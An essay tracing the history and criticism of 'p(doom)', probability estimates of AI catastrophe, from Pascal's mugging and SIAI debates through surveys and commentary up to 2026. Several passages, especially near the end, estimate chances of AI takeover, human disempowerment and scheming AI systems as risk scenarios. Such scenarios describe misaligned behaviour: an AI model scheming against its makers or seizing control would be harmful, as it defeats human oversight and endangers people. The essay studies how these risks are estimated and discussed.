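If Pascal thinks the mugger has a one in 1,000 chance of delivering a reward of 2,000, the expected reward is 2. If Pascal lowers the probability to one in a trillion, the mugger can promise two trillion. For any probability above zero, the mugger can always promise a finite reward that is large enough. In one of Yudkowsky's versions, the mugger wants five dollars and threatens to kill a number of people too large to write out in ordinary digits.

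Philosophers have proposed several responses to Pascal's mugging. One is to limit how much any outcome can matter. Hanson suggested another: the more people someone claims to be able to affect, the less we should believe him. If the probability falls as fast as the promised reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Yudkowsky objected that this rule would make us deny that we could affect a vast number of people even if we had overwhelming evidence that we could. The objection matters to anyone who thinks AI research today could decide the fate of all future generations.

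Some of SIAI's supporters did make arguments that resembled Pascal's mugging. One LessWrong member claimed that giving $1 a year saves an expected 10¹⁸ lives, which is possible only if one counts enormous numbers of future people. Discounting those lives at 5% a year for 300 years divides the total by 2.3 million, but that still leaves more than 400 billion lives saved for a dollar a year.

Yudkowsky's 10% avoids this because it doesn't require astronomical stakes. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone means 700 million expected deaths among people alive in 2011, which is alarming even without counting future generations. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. In context, the most natural reading of Yudkowsky's comment is that he was making this argument. Egan and Baez had objected to decisions based on very small probabilities, and he answered that this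 one wasn't small. His 1% condition fits this reading too, because he was telling them that he wouldn't appeal to the size of the future if the probability turned out to be low.

However, a high p(doom) only partly answers the objection, because the chance that a donation prevents the catastrophe can be tiny however likely the catastrophe is. On Salamon's figures, $100 saves 800 of seven billion people in expectation, equivalent to about a one-in-nine-million chance of saving everyone, so a sceptic can accept the 7% and still consider the argument a case of Pascal's mugging.

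The best reply is that many small contributions can add up to a large one. A single vote has a tiny chance of deciding a national election, but a million votes often decide one, and it would be strange to call voting a Pascal's mugging. The reply works if a well-funded research programme would have a decent chance of making AI safe, but not if even $100 million would have only a one-in-a-billion chance. Yudkowsky's 10% didn't help settle this, because it was an estimate of the danger, not of what SIAI could do about it.

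### Plainer speech than "probably"

People also gave numbers to make themselves understood. Anissimov defended the practice on these grounds in July 2010, accusing futurists who preferred vague phrases of "hedging yourself into meaninglessness".

Later that year, a player in the Irrationality Game took the opposite side. He claimed that a numerical probability for a common-sense belief is meaningless, "except perhaps as a vague figure of speech". He thought there were only two ways to get such a number. One is to translate a vague feeling of certainty into a percentage, which is arbitrary and conveys no more than words would. The other is to calculate it, but then the number is only the result of that calculation and doesn't describe how your brain reached its conclusion. He made an exception for subjects where people have a sound mathematical model.

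A member called xv15 answered that it doesn't matter where the number came from. If he is 54% sure of something, he said, he would take some bets and refuse others, and 54% marks the boundary. The player asked why he didn't calculate a dozen more digits and stand by those as well. xv15 said he could, but it was rarely worth the effort, while distinguishing 25% from 50% often was.

The player then thought of a counterexample to his own claim. Suppose someone says a project will probably fail, a colleague asks whether that means 90%, and the first person says it's more like 80%. The colleague has learned something he couldn't have learned from "probably" alone, so the player withdrew the word "vague". Another member added that ordinary speech has only three to five grades of confidence, while people using percentages really use ten to twenty, mostly multiples of ten. He compared this to rating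 someone's looks out of ten, which many find distasteful but people keep doing because words like "cute" and "gorgeous" have no agreed order.

By the end, the player accepted that numbers could convey a feeling more precisely than words, but he regarded them as metaphors and thought nobody should do mathematics with them. The member who had counted the grades of confidence disagreed. He thought you could calculate with your own subjective probabilities as long as you treated the result as cautiously as a study with too small a sample.

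If the player was right, Yudkowsky could reasonably tell Baez that the probability was "easily larger than 10%", but Salamon should never have multiplied her 7% by anything. Forbidding all calculation seems too strict, because comparing 10% with 1% is already a simple calculation, and its conclusion holds even if the numbers are quite inaccurate. Salamon's calculation needed more guesses, at least one of them much less certain than the 7%.

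As one member pointed out, people can be uncertain about their own probabilities. A single number also leaves out this uncertainty, which indicates how far new evidence is likely to move them. Two people might both say 10%, but one has just heard of the problem and would go to 40% after a good argument, while the other has studied it for years and would hardly move. Baez would have learned more about Yudkowsky's view if he had known which of the two Yudkowsky resembled.

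### A bid for status or money?

Tyler thought that organisations such as SIAI gave high estimates because fear attracts donations. In August 2010, the post *Other Existential Risks* criticised SIAI's public relations on related grounds. It objected to a comment in which Yudkowsky appeared to claim that his work had a higher expected value for humanity than virtually anybody else's. It argued that SIAI's staff shouldn't make such controversial claims without abundant evidence, because these claims put off the people it was most important to interest in existential risk.

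One member asked what Yudkowsky was supposed to say if a potential donor raised the question. The critic answered that organisations routinely reveal some things only when asked, and that he thought the claim was false anyway. Another member said you can't choose how confident you are, only how confident you appear, and that appearing less confident than you are is a form of lying.

A programmer replied that most people take confidence as a sign of status rather than a statement of probability. His colleagues complained that he said "maybe" and "probably" too often, as if certainty showed good character, even though "it'll probably work" accurately described his code. If he was right, giving a percentage is a poor way to seek status outside the rationalist community, because someone who says 10% is admitting a 90% chance that the catastrophe she fears won't happen.

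Another commenter thought the anger had more to do with values than with probabilities. If "value to humanity" includes everyone who might ever live, nearly any work on existential risk is worth more than nearly any other work, and most people don't accept that standard. He compared the reaction to how people resent vegetarians. If he was right, someone could agree with every probability SIAI gave and still find Yudkowsky's claim insulting.

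Yudkowsky's defenders said that he had published at least ten novels' worth of material supporting his views. The critic had read about a thousand pages of it and found it full of insight, but not convincing on this point. In *Other Existential Risks* he also rejected the idea that readers should defer to Yudkowsky's intelligence, citing Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, who gave up mathematics to work on the survival of the species and was hopeless at politics. He concluded that SIAI could credibly claim that AI deserved priority, but not with confidence. In 2014 he added a note saying that the institute had changed and his criticisms no longer applied.

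This dispute is weak evidence that people stated probabilities to gain status, because the claim that started it included no probability. The critic complained that SIAI sounded too sure and had published too few numbers. Yudkowsky's comment to Baez doesn't fit the theory well either. He named conditions under which donors should give their money elsewhere, which a fundraiser has little reason to do, although the offer was fairly safe because he would be judging the arguments himself.

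The theory is better supported in Salamon's case. Her talk ended with an appeal to fund AI research and SIAI, and her result was remarkably favourable to her employer. But a speaker who honestly believed the figure would have made the same appeal. Salamon also warned the audience about the calculation at the time and later withdrew her claim that it was robust. Her motives matter less to a donor than the fact that she didn't justify her claim about what $100 could do.

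### Can a sceptic say one in a million?

By 2015 some of the disputed numbers came from sceptics. That August the Global Priorities Project, a research group, published an online calculator for estimating how much to worry about AI. Users chose the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century from a menu that ran from 90% down to 0.01%. Several people complained that the lowest option was too high. One of them put the probability of even human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less".

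Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex with a post about overconfidence. He cited experiments in which people who said they were 99% sure of an answer were wrong about 20% of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time. Someone whose chance of error really was one in a million could expect one mistake in a million similar statements. Alexander calculated that a million predictions about the next century's technology, at 25 to a page, would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*.

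Alexander admitted that such confidence is sometimes justified. We can say that a particular lottery ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, because we know how many tickets there are and that only one will win. There is no such model for AI, and even with one, a forecaster would need to be 99.9999% sure that it was the right model. Alexander mentioned an investment bank whose model gave its trading strategy a 1 in 10¹³⁵ chance of missing its targets in a given year. The strategy missed them the next year, in the financial crisis.

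He also showed that a tiny probability commits people to opinions they may never have considered. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering produces people far more intelligent than any who have lived, and a 1% chance that they then build human-level AI within the century. That path alone has a probability of one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the sceptic's total of one in a million. Or suppose there is a 10% chance that human intelligence is mostly a scaled-up version of a rat's, and a 10% chance that researchers can build something as clever as a rat this century. The probability of that path is one in 100. To keep the total at one in a million, the sceptic has to be almost certain that every such path will fail.

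For comparison, Alexander used a survey of leading AI researchers. He reported that they gave a 70% chance of human-level AI within a century, a 50% chance of superintelligence if that happened, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe given human-level AI. He multiplied all three to get a risk of around 4%. But the 10% was already conditional on human-level AI, so the 50% arguably doesn't belong in the calculation. Without it, the product is 7%.

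A common reply is that AI involves "Knightian uncertainty", the economists' term for uncertainty too deep for probabilities. Alexander answered that a bank that fails loses the same amount of money whichever kind of uncertainty it faced. He thought deep uncertainty was a reason to avoid extreme confidence but didn't justify ignoring the risk.

This is a convincing argument against an estimate of one in a million, but it does little to show that the risk is high. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 0.5% isn't claiming extraordinary accuracy, and by the rule Yudkowsky gave Baez in 2011, she should work on something else. The argument also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Alexander argued that two reasonable people shouldn't end up 99.9% sure of opposite answers, since each should take the other's confidence as a sign that they may have missed something themselves. In a LessWrong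 survey with about 1,400 respondents, around 80 were at least 99.9% sure that our galaxy contains other intelligent life, and about 170 were at least that sure it doesn't.

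## How did p(doom) become a standard question by 2023, and why did some rationalists reject it?

By 2015 people were used to arguing about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but few called it p(doom). The term caught on between late 2021 and the summer of 2023. Some rationalists were unhappy about this, including Yudkowsky, who had helped teach the community to think in probabilities but now asked people to stop exchanging p(doom) estimates.

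### Bensinger's survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the former SIAI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. Most of the recipients worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind or a few smaller research groups.

Both questions asked for the chance that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been. The cause was too little technical research on AI safety in one question, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted in the other. Another team had recently asked a similar group about existential catastrophe from AI in general, and 75 people had answered.

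| Cause of the loss | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research (Bensinger) | About 30% | 20% |
| AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted (Bensinger) | About 40% | 30% |
| AI in general, including deliberate misuse (other team) | 23% | 10% |

The last row covers the most causes, so it should have the highest figures, but it has the lowest. One likely reason is that more of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI: 5 of the 27 who told him where they worked, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. Those five gave a mean answer of 80% to his second question. This can't be the whole explanation, because his respondents at other named organisations still had a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. The other survey also offered a menu of answers with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal.

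Bensinger suspected that pessimists were less willing than optimists to publish a number. He thought that people sound like sober scientists when they call a danger unlikely but worth attention, and like crackpots when they call it likely. This is the opposite of Tyler's theory that people exaggerate to get noticed. The evidence for Bensinger's suspicion was weak, though, since earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower averages than his survey did.

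The survey also tested Bensinger's 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a risk much like the one in his first question. Of the 19 respondents from those organisations, 11 (58%) did. Bensinger published the result and said he should have hedged more.

Neither of Bensinger's questions mentioned doom, and people disagreed about what "drastically less" meant. Bensinger counted the loss of 10% of the future's value as a catastrophe, whereas Ord uses the term only when little of that value remains. One respondent said his answer was a compromise between two readings of the phrase, one describing a ruined world and the other a wonderful world that could have been even better.

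Those distinctions soon disappeared. In March 2024 *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, Thomas's article in the British magazine the Spectator, listed experts' p(doom)s using figures collected by the campaign group PauseAI. One entry, "AI Safety Researchers", was 30%, the mean from 44 researchers in 2021. That matches Bensinger's first question, which concerned only the damage from doing too little technical research. Hinton's 10%, on the same list, referred to extinction within 30 years if nobody regulates AI. By then people were applying the label p(doom) to any alarming number about AI, including numbers from before the label became popular.

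### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published the essay usually known as "Death with Dignity" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making a powerful AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and wouldn't try very hard either. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. For example, he thought humanity would die with more dignity if someone had first warned the managers of an AI project.

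He then measured dignity in bits, using humanity's log-odds of survival. One bit is a doubling of the odds, so a project that doubles a very small chance of survival earns one bit of dignity. The table shows the effect of doubling the odds from different starting points.

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
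| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

On a percentage scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% looks like almost nothing. On a log-odds scale, it's as big a step as going from 50% to 67%, so someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless can still see progress. But equal steps in log-odds can save very different numbers of lives. With eight billion people alive, the step from 0.1% saves 8 million lives in expectation, and the step from 50% saves 1.3 billion. Yudkowsky knew this, and said he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely and was now trying a little less hard.

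The essay was gloomy, but he insisted that people shouldn't lie about the danger, panic in public or try desperate schemes. He also rejected acting as though an unlikely plan would work because everyone would die otherwise. People who reason this way, he said, tend to make one comfortable assumption after another until they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't real.

### GPT-4 and the press

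OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023. That month, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models (Goudarzi, 2023). At the end of May, over 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023).

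The May statement gave no probability, but a journalist who reads that AI might kill everyone will naturally ask how likely that is. In early July, the philosopher Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had been offering predictions called "P(doom)" for months. Scientific American ran the same essay as *AI Is an Existential Threat*, so a term from LessWrong was now appearing in general magazines.

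In December 2023, Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* explained p(doom) as slang for signalling an opinion. It also used the number to sort people into camps, saying that a high p(doom) makes you a "doomer", someone who thinks AI is developing too fast and too recklessly.

By 2023, p(doom) was a standard question among people who worked on AI or wrote about it, but not yet among the wider public. When Thomas published his list in March 2024, he told readers they had probably never heard of p(doom) and invited them to try it on their friends.

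### Three accounts of how the term spread

Raemon, a LessWrong member, had assumed for a while that Yudkowsky more or less invented p(doom), and was surprised to find him complaining about it on X. Raemon reposted the thread in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025) to correct the record. The thread includes a short argument about who was to blame for p(doom).

The commenter Orthonormal told Yudkowsky that p(doom) was a predictable outgrowth of the discussion "Death with Dignity" had started, because Yudkowsky had written about success in terms of remote log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that he had been urging people to shift the log-odds and had never "tried to give an absolute number".

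He was right that the essay gives no exact estimate, but it's hard not to infer a rough one. He wrote that doubling our chances of survival would only take them "from 0% to 0%". If he was rounding to the nearest percent, those chances were below 0.25%, which would put his p(doom) above 99.75%. He probably didn't mean the rounding so literally, but a reader who wanted to know how hopeless he thought things were would still have asked for the number he left out.

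Orthonormal's account of the term's origin doesn't fit the dates. Tyler had used it in 2009. Another LessWrong member searching for early uses found that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had written "p(doom)" in one of the conversations that MIRI organised in late 2021. According to MIRI, Shah's discussion with Yudkowsky took place from 6 to 14 November 2021. MIRI published it as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* on 2 March 2022, a month before "Death with Dignity". A commenter on Raemon's post remembered people in the San Francisco Bay Area asking about p(doom), "annoyingly and unproductively", before that essay appeared.

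A weaker version of Orthonormal's account may still be true, in which the essay made an existing term far more popular. Yudkowsky had also talked about dying with more dignity in the conversations of November 2021, so he was already expressing the essay's mood at about the time Shah was using the term. Nobody has shown that either the mood or the term led to the other.

Raemon thought the term came more generally from a culture "that puts probabilities on things". This fits the dates much better, since the Oxford survey of 2008 and LessWrong's surveys from 2009 on all came first. But it doesn't explain the timing, because the same culture had existed for more than a decade without using Tyler's notation much. Something else must have changed around 2022.

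Yudkowsky described p(doom) as a replacement for "AI timelines", people's guesses at when advanced AI would arrive. He said he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up timelines at parties, and just as they seemed to be listening, they "invented" p(doom) to trade instead. Fashion may have shifted this way, but the question wasn't new. LessWrong's 2009 survey had already asked for both a timeline and a chance of catastrophe.

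One commenter on the thread pointed out that "p(doom)" is short enough to fit in a tweet and can be understood when shouted across a house party. Another thought people repeated it because they were anxious. Both explanations for its popularity seem plausible, and both would have mattered more after ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and gave many more people a reason to be anxious about AI. The question itself probably came from the habit, and the short form probably caught on because the audience grew so suddenly in 2023.

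### Yudkowsky's five objections

In the same thread, Yudkowsky called p(doom) slightly less silly than timelines as a marker of personal identity, and listed what was wrong with it:

1. The probability that matters is the probability of doom given some course of action.
2. People who give the same number may have very different ideas about how AI works.
3. The feelings behind the number are rough log-odds, and forcing them into figures "may do violence to your own mind".
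4. Most people have never had the basic training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to state the number meaningfully.
5. In practice it works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the factual questions that ought to come first.

In an invented example that illustrates his complaints about actions and identical numbers, Ann and Ben both think there is a 40% chance that governments will agree to halt AI development.

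| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doom if there is no halt | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of doom if there is a halt | 5% | 50% |
| p(doom) | 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50% | 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 50% = 50% |

Both will say "50%" and may conclude that they agree. But Ann thinks a halt would lower the risk by 75 percentage points, and Ben thinks it wouldn't lower the risk at all. They would have found this disagreement at once if they had shared their figures from the first two rows. So these complaints are strong objections to a single unconditional number, but they barely apply to probabilities in general.

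His worry about violence to the mind goes further, and resembles his 2008 advice against inventing numbers without a numerical method. One commenter had often seen him say this but had never seen a long defence of it, and thought the gains in clarity and consistency outweighed the drawbacks.

Another commenter tried to supply the defence by comparing a credence to an average. Suppose two people tell each other that their data average seven. They will assume they agree, though one may have averaged 6 and 8 and the other 1 and 13. Before they spoke, they at least knew that they knew nothing about each other's data. The commenter also avoided putting numbers in LessWrong posts, because about half the comments would then be about the number. The comparison is a good argument for explaining how one reached a figure, but it doesn't show that forming the figure damages anyone's thinking. The commenter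 himself found the exercise useful for clarifying his views.

Yudkowsky's complaint about training also casts doubt on trained forecasters, which he may not have intended. It's not clear that they do much better than untrained ones on this question, because no one can test their calibration on human extinction.

Others also saw that people were treating the number as a sign of which side someone was on. One commenter complained that people tell each other to ignore anyone whose p(doom) is too high or too low, so each side hears less and less from those who disagree. Raemon also quoted the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, who had refused to give an interviewer his p(doom) because asking for off-the-cuff numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do".

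Most lists of p(doom)s still include Yudkowsky. Thomas put him at over 99%, and other lists have him at over 95%. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, also has a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which defines p(doom) and quotes the figures of prominent scientists. Someone can think the numbers are a poor way to exchange ideas and still cite them as proof that leading scientists are frightened. But the page suggests that a p(doom) can persuade outsiders more quickly than Yudkowsky's preferred question can.

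### His replacement question, and the replies

Yudkowsky suggested that people ask each other something else: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

At its best, this leads people to reveal much more than a percentage would. One commenter on Raemon's post believed that no method could make a superintelligence reliably safe. He said that if building human-level AI requires models many times larger than today's, the minimum policy is a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by the United States and China through a treaty. If a training run costing less than $50 million could do it, he thought perhaps no policy would be enough. His answer tells a listener what he fears, what he wants done, and which fact about the cost of training would change his mind.

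But many readers couldn't tell what the question meant. One asked whether the policy was supposed to be a United Nations treaty, American regulation, or the decisions of twenty people at the top AI companies. Several noticed that there may be no policy that is both necessary and sufficient, because if either a treaty or a technical breakthrough would be enough, neither is necessary. Asking for "a minimal sufficient policy" would avoid this problem.

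The word "prevent" in Yudkowsky's question caused the most trouble. Every policy leaves some risk of extinction, so one reader asked whether he wanted a policy that reduced it to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Someone replied that this was like being told how to fix a door and objecting that a new hinge only has a certain probability of working. The counterargument was that doors are far easier to reason about than the future, because nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France within 50 years, though they could have discussed which policies made peace more likely. That seems right, and it means that a precise answer to Yudkowsky's question has to reintroduce a probability of extinction.

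Another commenter rejected the complaint. He called the chance of an AI takeover "a totally reasonable question" and said it would be crazy to discuss the risk without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. He objected instead that p(doom) mixes up takeover, extinction from any cause, extinction from AI and the loss of everything valuable in the future, which he thought had quite different probabilities. Most of the numbers he used in his work were conditional, such as the risk if AI systems turn out to be scheming against their makers, or if a responsible company has a three-year lead over its rivals.

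Raemon agreed with much of Yudkowsky's criticism but wanted to fix the practice rather than drop it. He thought most people should give a range, such as "somewhere between X and Y%", that is no more precise than they have reason to trust. He preferred ranges to words like "probably" because people mean different things by those words. He also wanted people to separate the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions, from the chance of doom all things considered, because how hard the problem is and how well humanity will handle it are different questions.

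The distinction is useful, but one reply warned that someone would eventually repeat the conditional number without its condition. Nobody will build superintelligence with exactly today's techniques, the reply argued, so for people who expect methods to improve, the conditional number will be much higher than the overall one. Christiano's experience with headlines in 2023 suggests that this worry is justified.

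A commenter on King's post argued that these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so any p(doom) really means "between 0% and 100%". Another replied that the factor should apply to the odds. For an estimate of 10%, this gives a range from about 1% to about 50%, which is wide but still excludes both LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's.

### Should anyone say it in public?

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King objected that the term was ambiguous and that it was bad rhetoric. Explicit probabilities are strange to most people, and so is the claim that AI might kill everyone. He expected listeners who heard both at once to reject both. People who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible could dismiss the number as made up, and the argument would then shift to the philosophy of probability. He noted that campaigners had warned the world about nuclear war and climate change without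 leading with personal probabilities.

He also called the term a "shibboleth", a word that shows which group the speaker belongs to. Some people used a high p(doom) to open conversations or to show that they belonged, and he remembered a joke on Twitter that too low a number could get you barred from the "cuddle pile" at effective altruist gatherings. Outsiders could treat "doomers" as one group and dismiss them all when one made a bad argument. King advised speakers to define the event when talking to people who understand probability, and to use ordinary sentences such as "It's risky" with everyone else.

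Some readers thought this would fail, because if a campaigner says AI is risky, an opponent will reply that every technology is risky and we're still here, which is hard to answer without discussing how likely the danger is. Another reader doubted that the term was the problem, because believing that AI may well kill everyone sets a person apart far more than any notation does. King replied that people often react to words more than to ideas.

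The kind of language King recommended got a rough test in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic, used almost exactly that language in a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had drawn more than 110 million views. The reaction became much stronger after Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction in the next decade at over 10%.

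Hubinger had named both the event and the period, so his number was much clearer than most p(doom)s. People still reacted badly to it in some of the ways King had feared. Many called it a blunder or a way of marketing Anthropic through fear, a tactic Tyler had accused SIAI of using. Axios explained that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, whereas outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one-in-ten chance of disaster. But Axios also described an online panic and growing alarm in Washington, which a campaigner might count as success. Hubinger had also said that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reaction was due to the percentage.

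### A "dumb meme"?

In 2026, another LessWrong member called p(doom) a "dumb meme". He spent much of his post on the term's vagueness. He had met people who thought AI might kill 99.999% of humanity and keep a few thousand people for science, but who gave a p(doom) of roughly zero because some people would survive. He also made two arguments that King and Yudkowsky hadn't developed.

One objection was that sharing p(doom)s can lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose people are guessing the number of beans in a jar. The first writes 1,000. An expert is about to write 5,000, but sees the first guess and lowers hers to 3,000. That makes sense if she only wants her own guess to be accurate. But anyone who now averages the two guesses gets 2,000 instead of 3,000, because the first guess has influenced the result twice. Hinton's two figures, from before and after he took other people's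 views into account, differ in the same way. Lists of p(doom)s usually don't separate the two kinds.

The author would rather hear what had changed someone's mind. He imagined a born pessimist called Gloomer, who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will die out, then learns of a promising safety technique and lowers his odds to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still 90%, but the evidence cut his odds by a factor of 11, and a listener with a different starting point can apply that factor to their own odds. Someone who began at even odds and accepted the same evidence would end up with a p(doom) of about 8%.

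His other argument was that p(doom) encourages fatalism. It would be odd to estimate the probability that you will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, because you can just decide. Similarly, when heads of AI companies predict that their rivals won't slow down, they are also telling those rivals that they don't intend to slow down themselves. He had also met people whose p(doom) was low because they were sure humanity would see the danger and stop in time. Anyone who heard only their number would conclude that there was no need to stop.

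Commenters disputed this. One said he could predict that he wouldn't say "Zimbabwe", since he was alone and typing. He also estimated that his best and worst possible behaviour would change p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points, so a single number was accurate enough for him. Others answered that many people acting on similar reasoning can change a great deal together, as voters do. Both views can be right, because an individual without much influence can reasonably treat the future as something to forecast, but a government or a leading AI company can't, and for them the conditional probabilities matter more.

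The best defence of p(doom) came from Liron Shapira, who asks guests for the number on his interview show, Doom Debates. He agreed that it would be pointless to argue over 30% or 70%. But he said that more than a third of his guests either gave a number below 10% or above 90% or objected to the idea of such a probability, and that their opinions on policy often followed from that. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Shapira found their disagreement much clearer once Tegmark had answered over 90% and Ball under 0.1%. He thought the question yielded only about one bit of information, but that this bit was important.

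Another commenter had noticed that some cheerful AI safety researchers privately expect to die. They say the risk is "high" if you ask how high it is, as a climate scientist might about climate change, but if you ask for their p(doom), they often complain about the question and then give an answer that shows how serious they think the risk is. A participant in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament said that arguing over a well-defined version of the question had been frustrating, but had shown him that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century.

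### The February 2026 survey

Practice had improved by the time of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers of a survey asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" and published the answers of the 59 who consented.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 25% |
| Mean | 34% |
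| Range of the middle half | 14% to 50% |
| Lowest and highest answers | 5% and 95% |
| Respondents at 70% or above | 9 of 59 |

The question specifies an outcome and a date, and the organisers reported the spread as well as the averages. They asked separately when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. People who expected it sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was −0.25, so differences in timing account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

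"Permanent human disempowerment" was hard to define. One respondent wouldn't count a future without humans like us as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the probability of extinction below 10% and that of disempowerment much higher, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The question also didn't specify AI as the cause. One person said most of his probability of full extinction came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

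The question wasn't conditional on any policy either, so it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's main demand. The organisers came closer by also asking what people wanted done. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state.

The larger problem is who answered. The organisers warned that people who work on existential risk have mostly already decided that it deserves their attention. A critic went further in the comments, saying that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, and had recommended memos promoting some of those ideas. He estimated that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the group was selected, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. In a survey of AI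 researchers in late 2023, the median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years was 5%, and the mean was 14.4%. Those researchers hadn't chosen to work on existential risk, but most had chosen to build AI, which may also have influenced their answers.

In the comments on the survey, a researcher gave one of the more careful estimates, putting the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive in expectation and carry a 25% chance of literal extinction within 300 years. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives about a 9% chance that a takeover happens in the next decade and leads to extinction. His p(doom) could therefore be 35% or 9%, depending on whether "doom" meant takeover or extinction.
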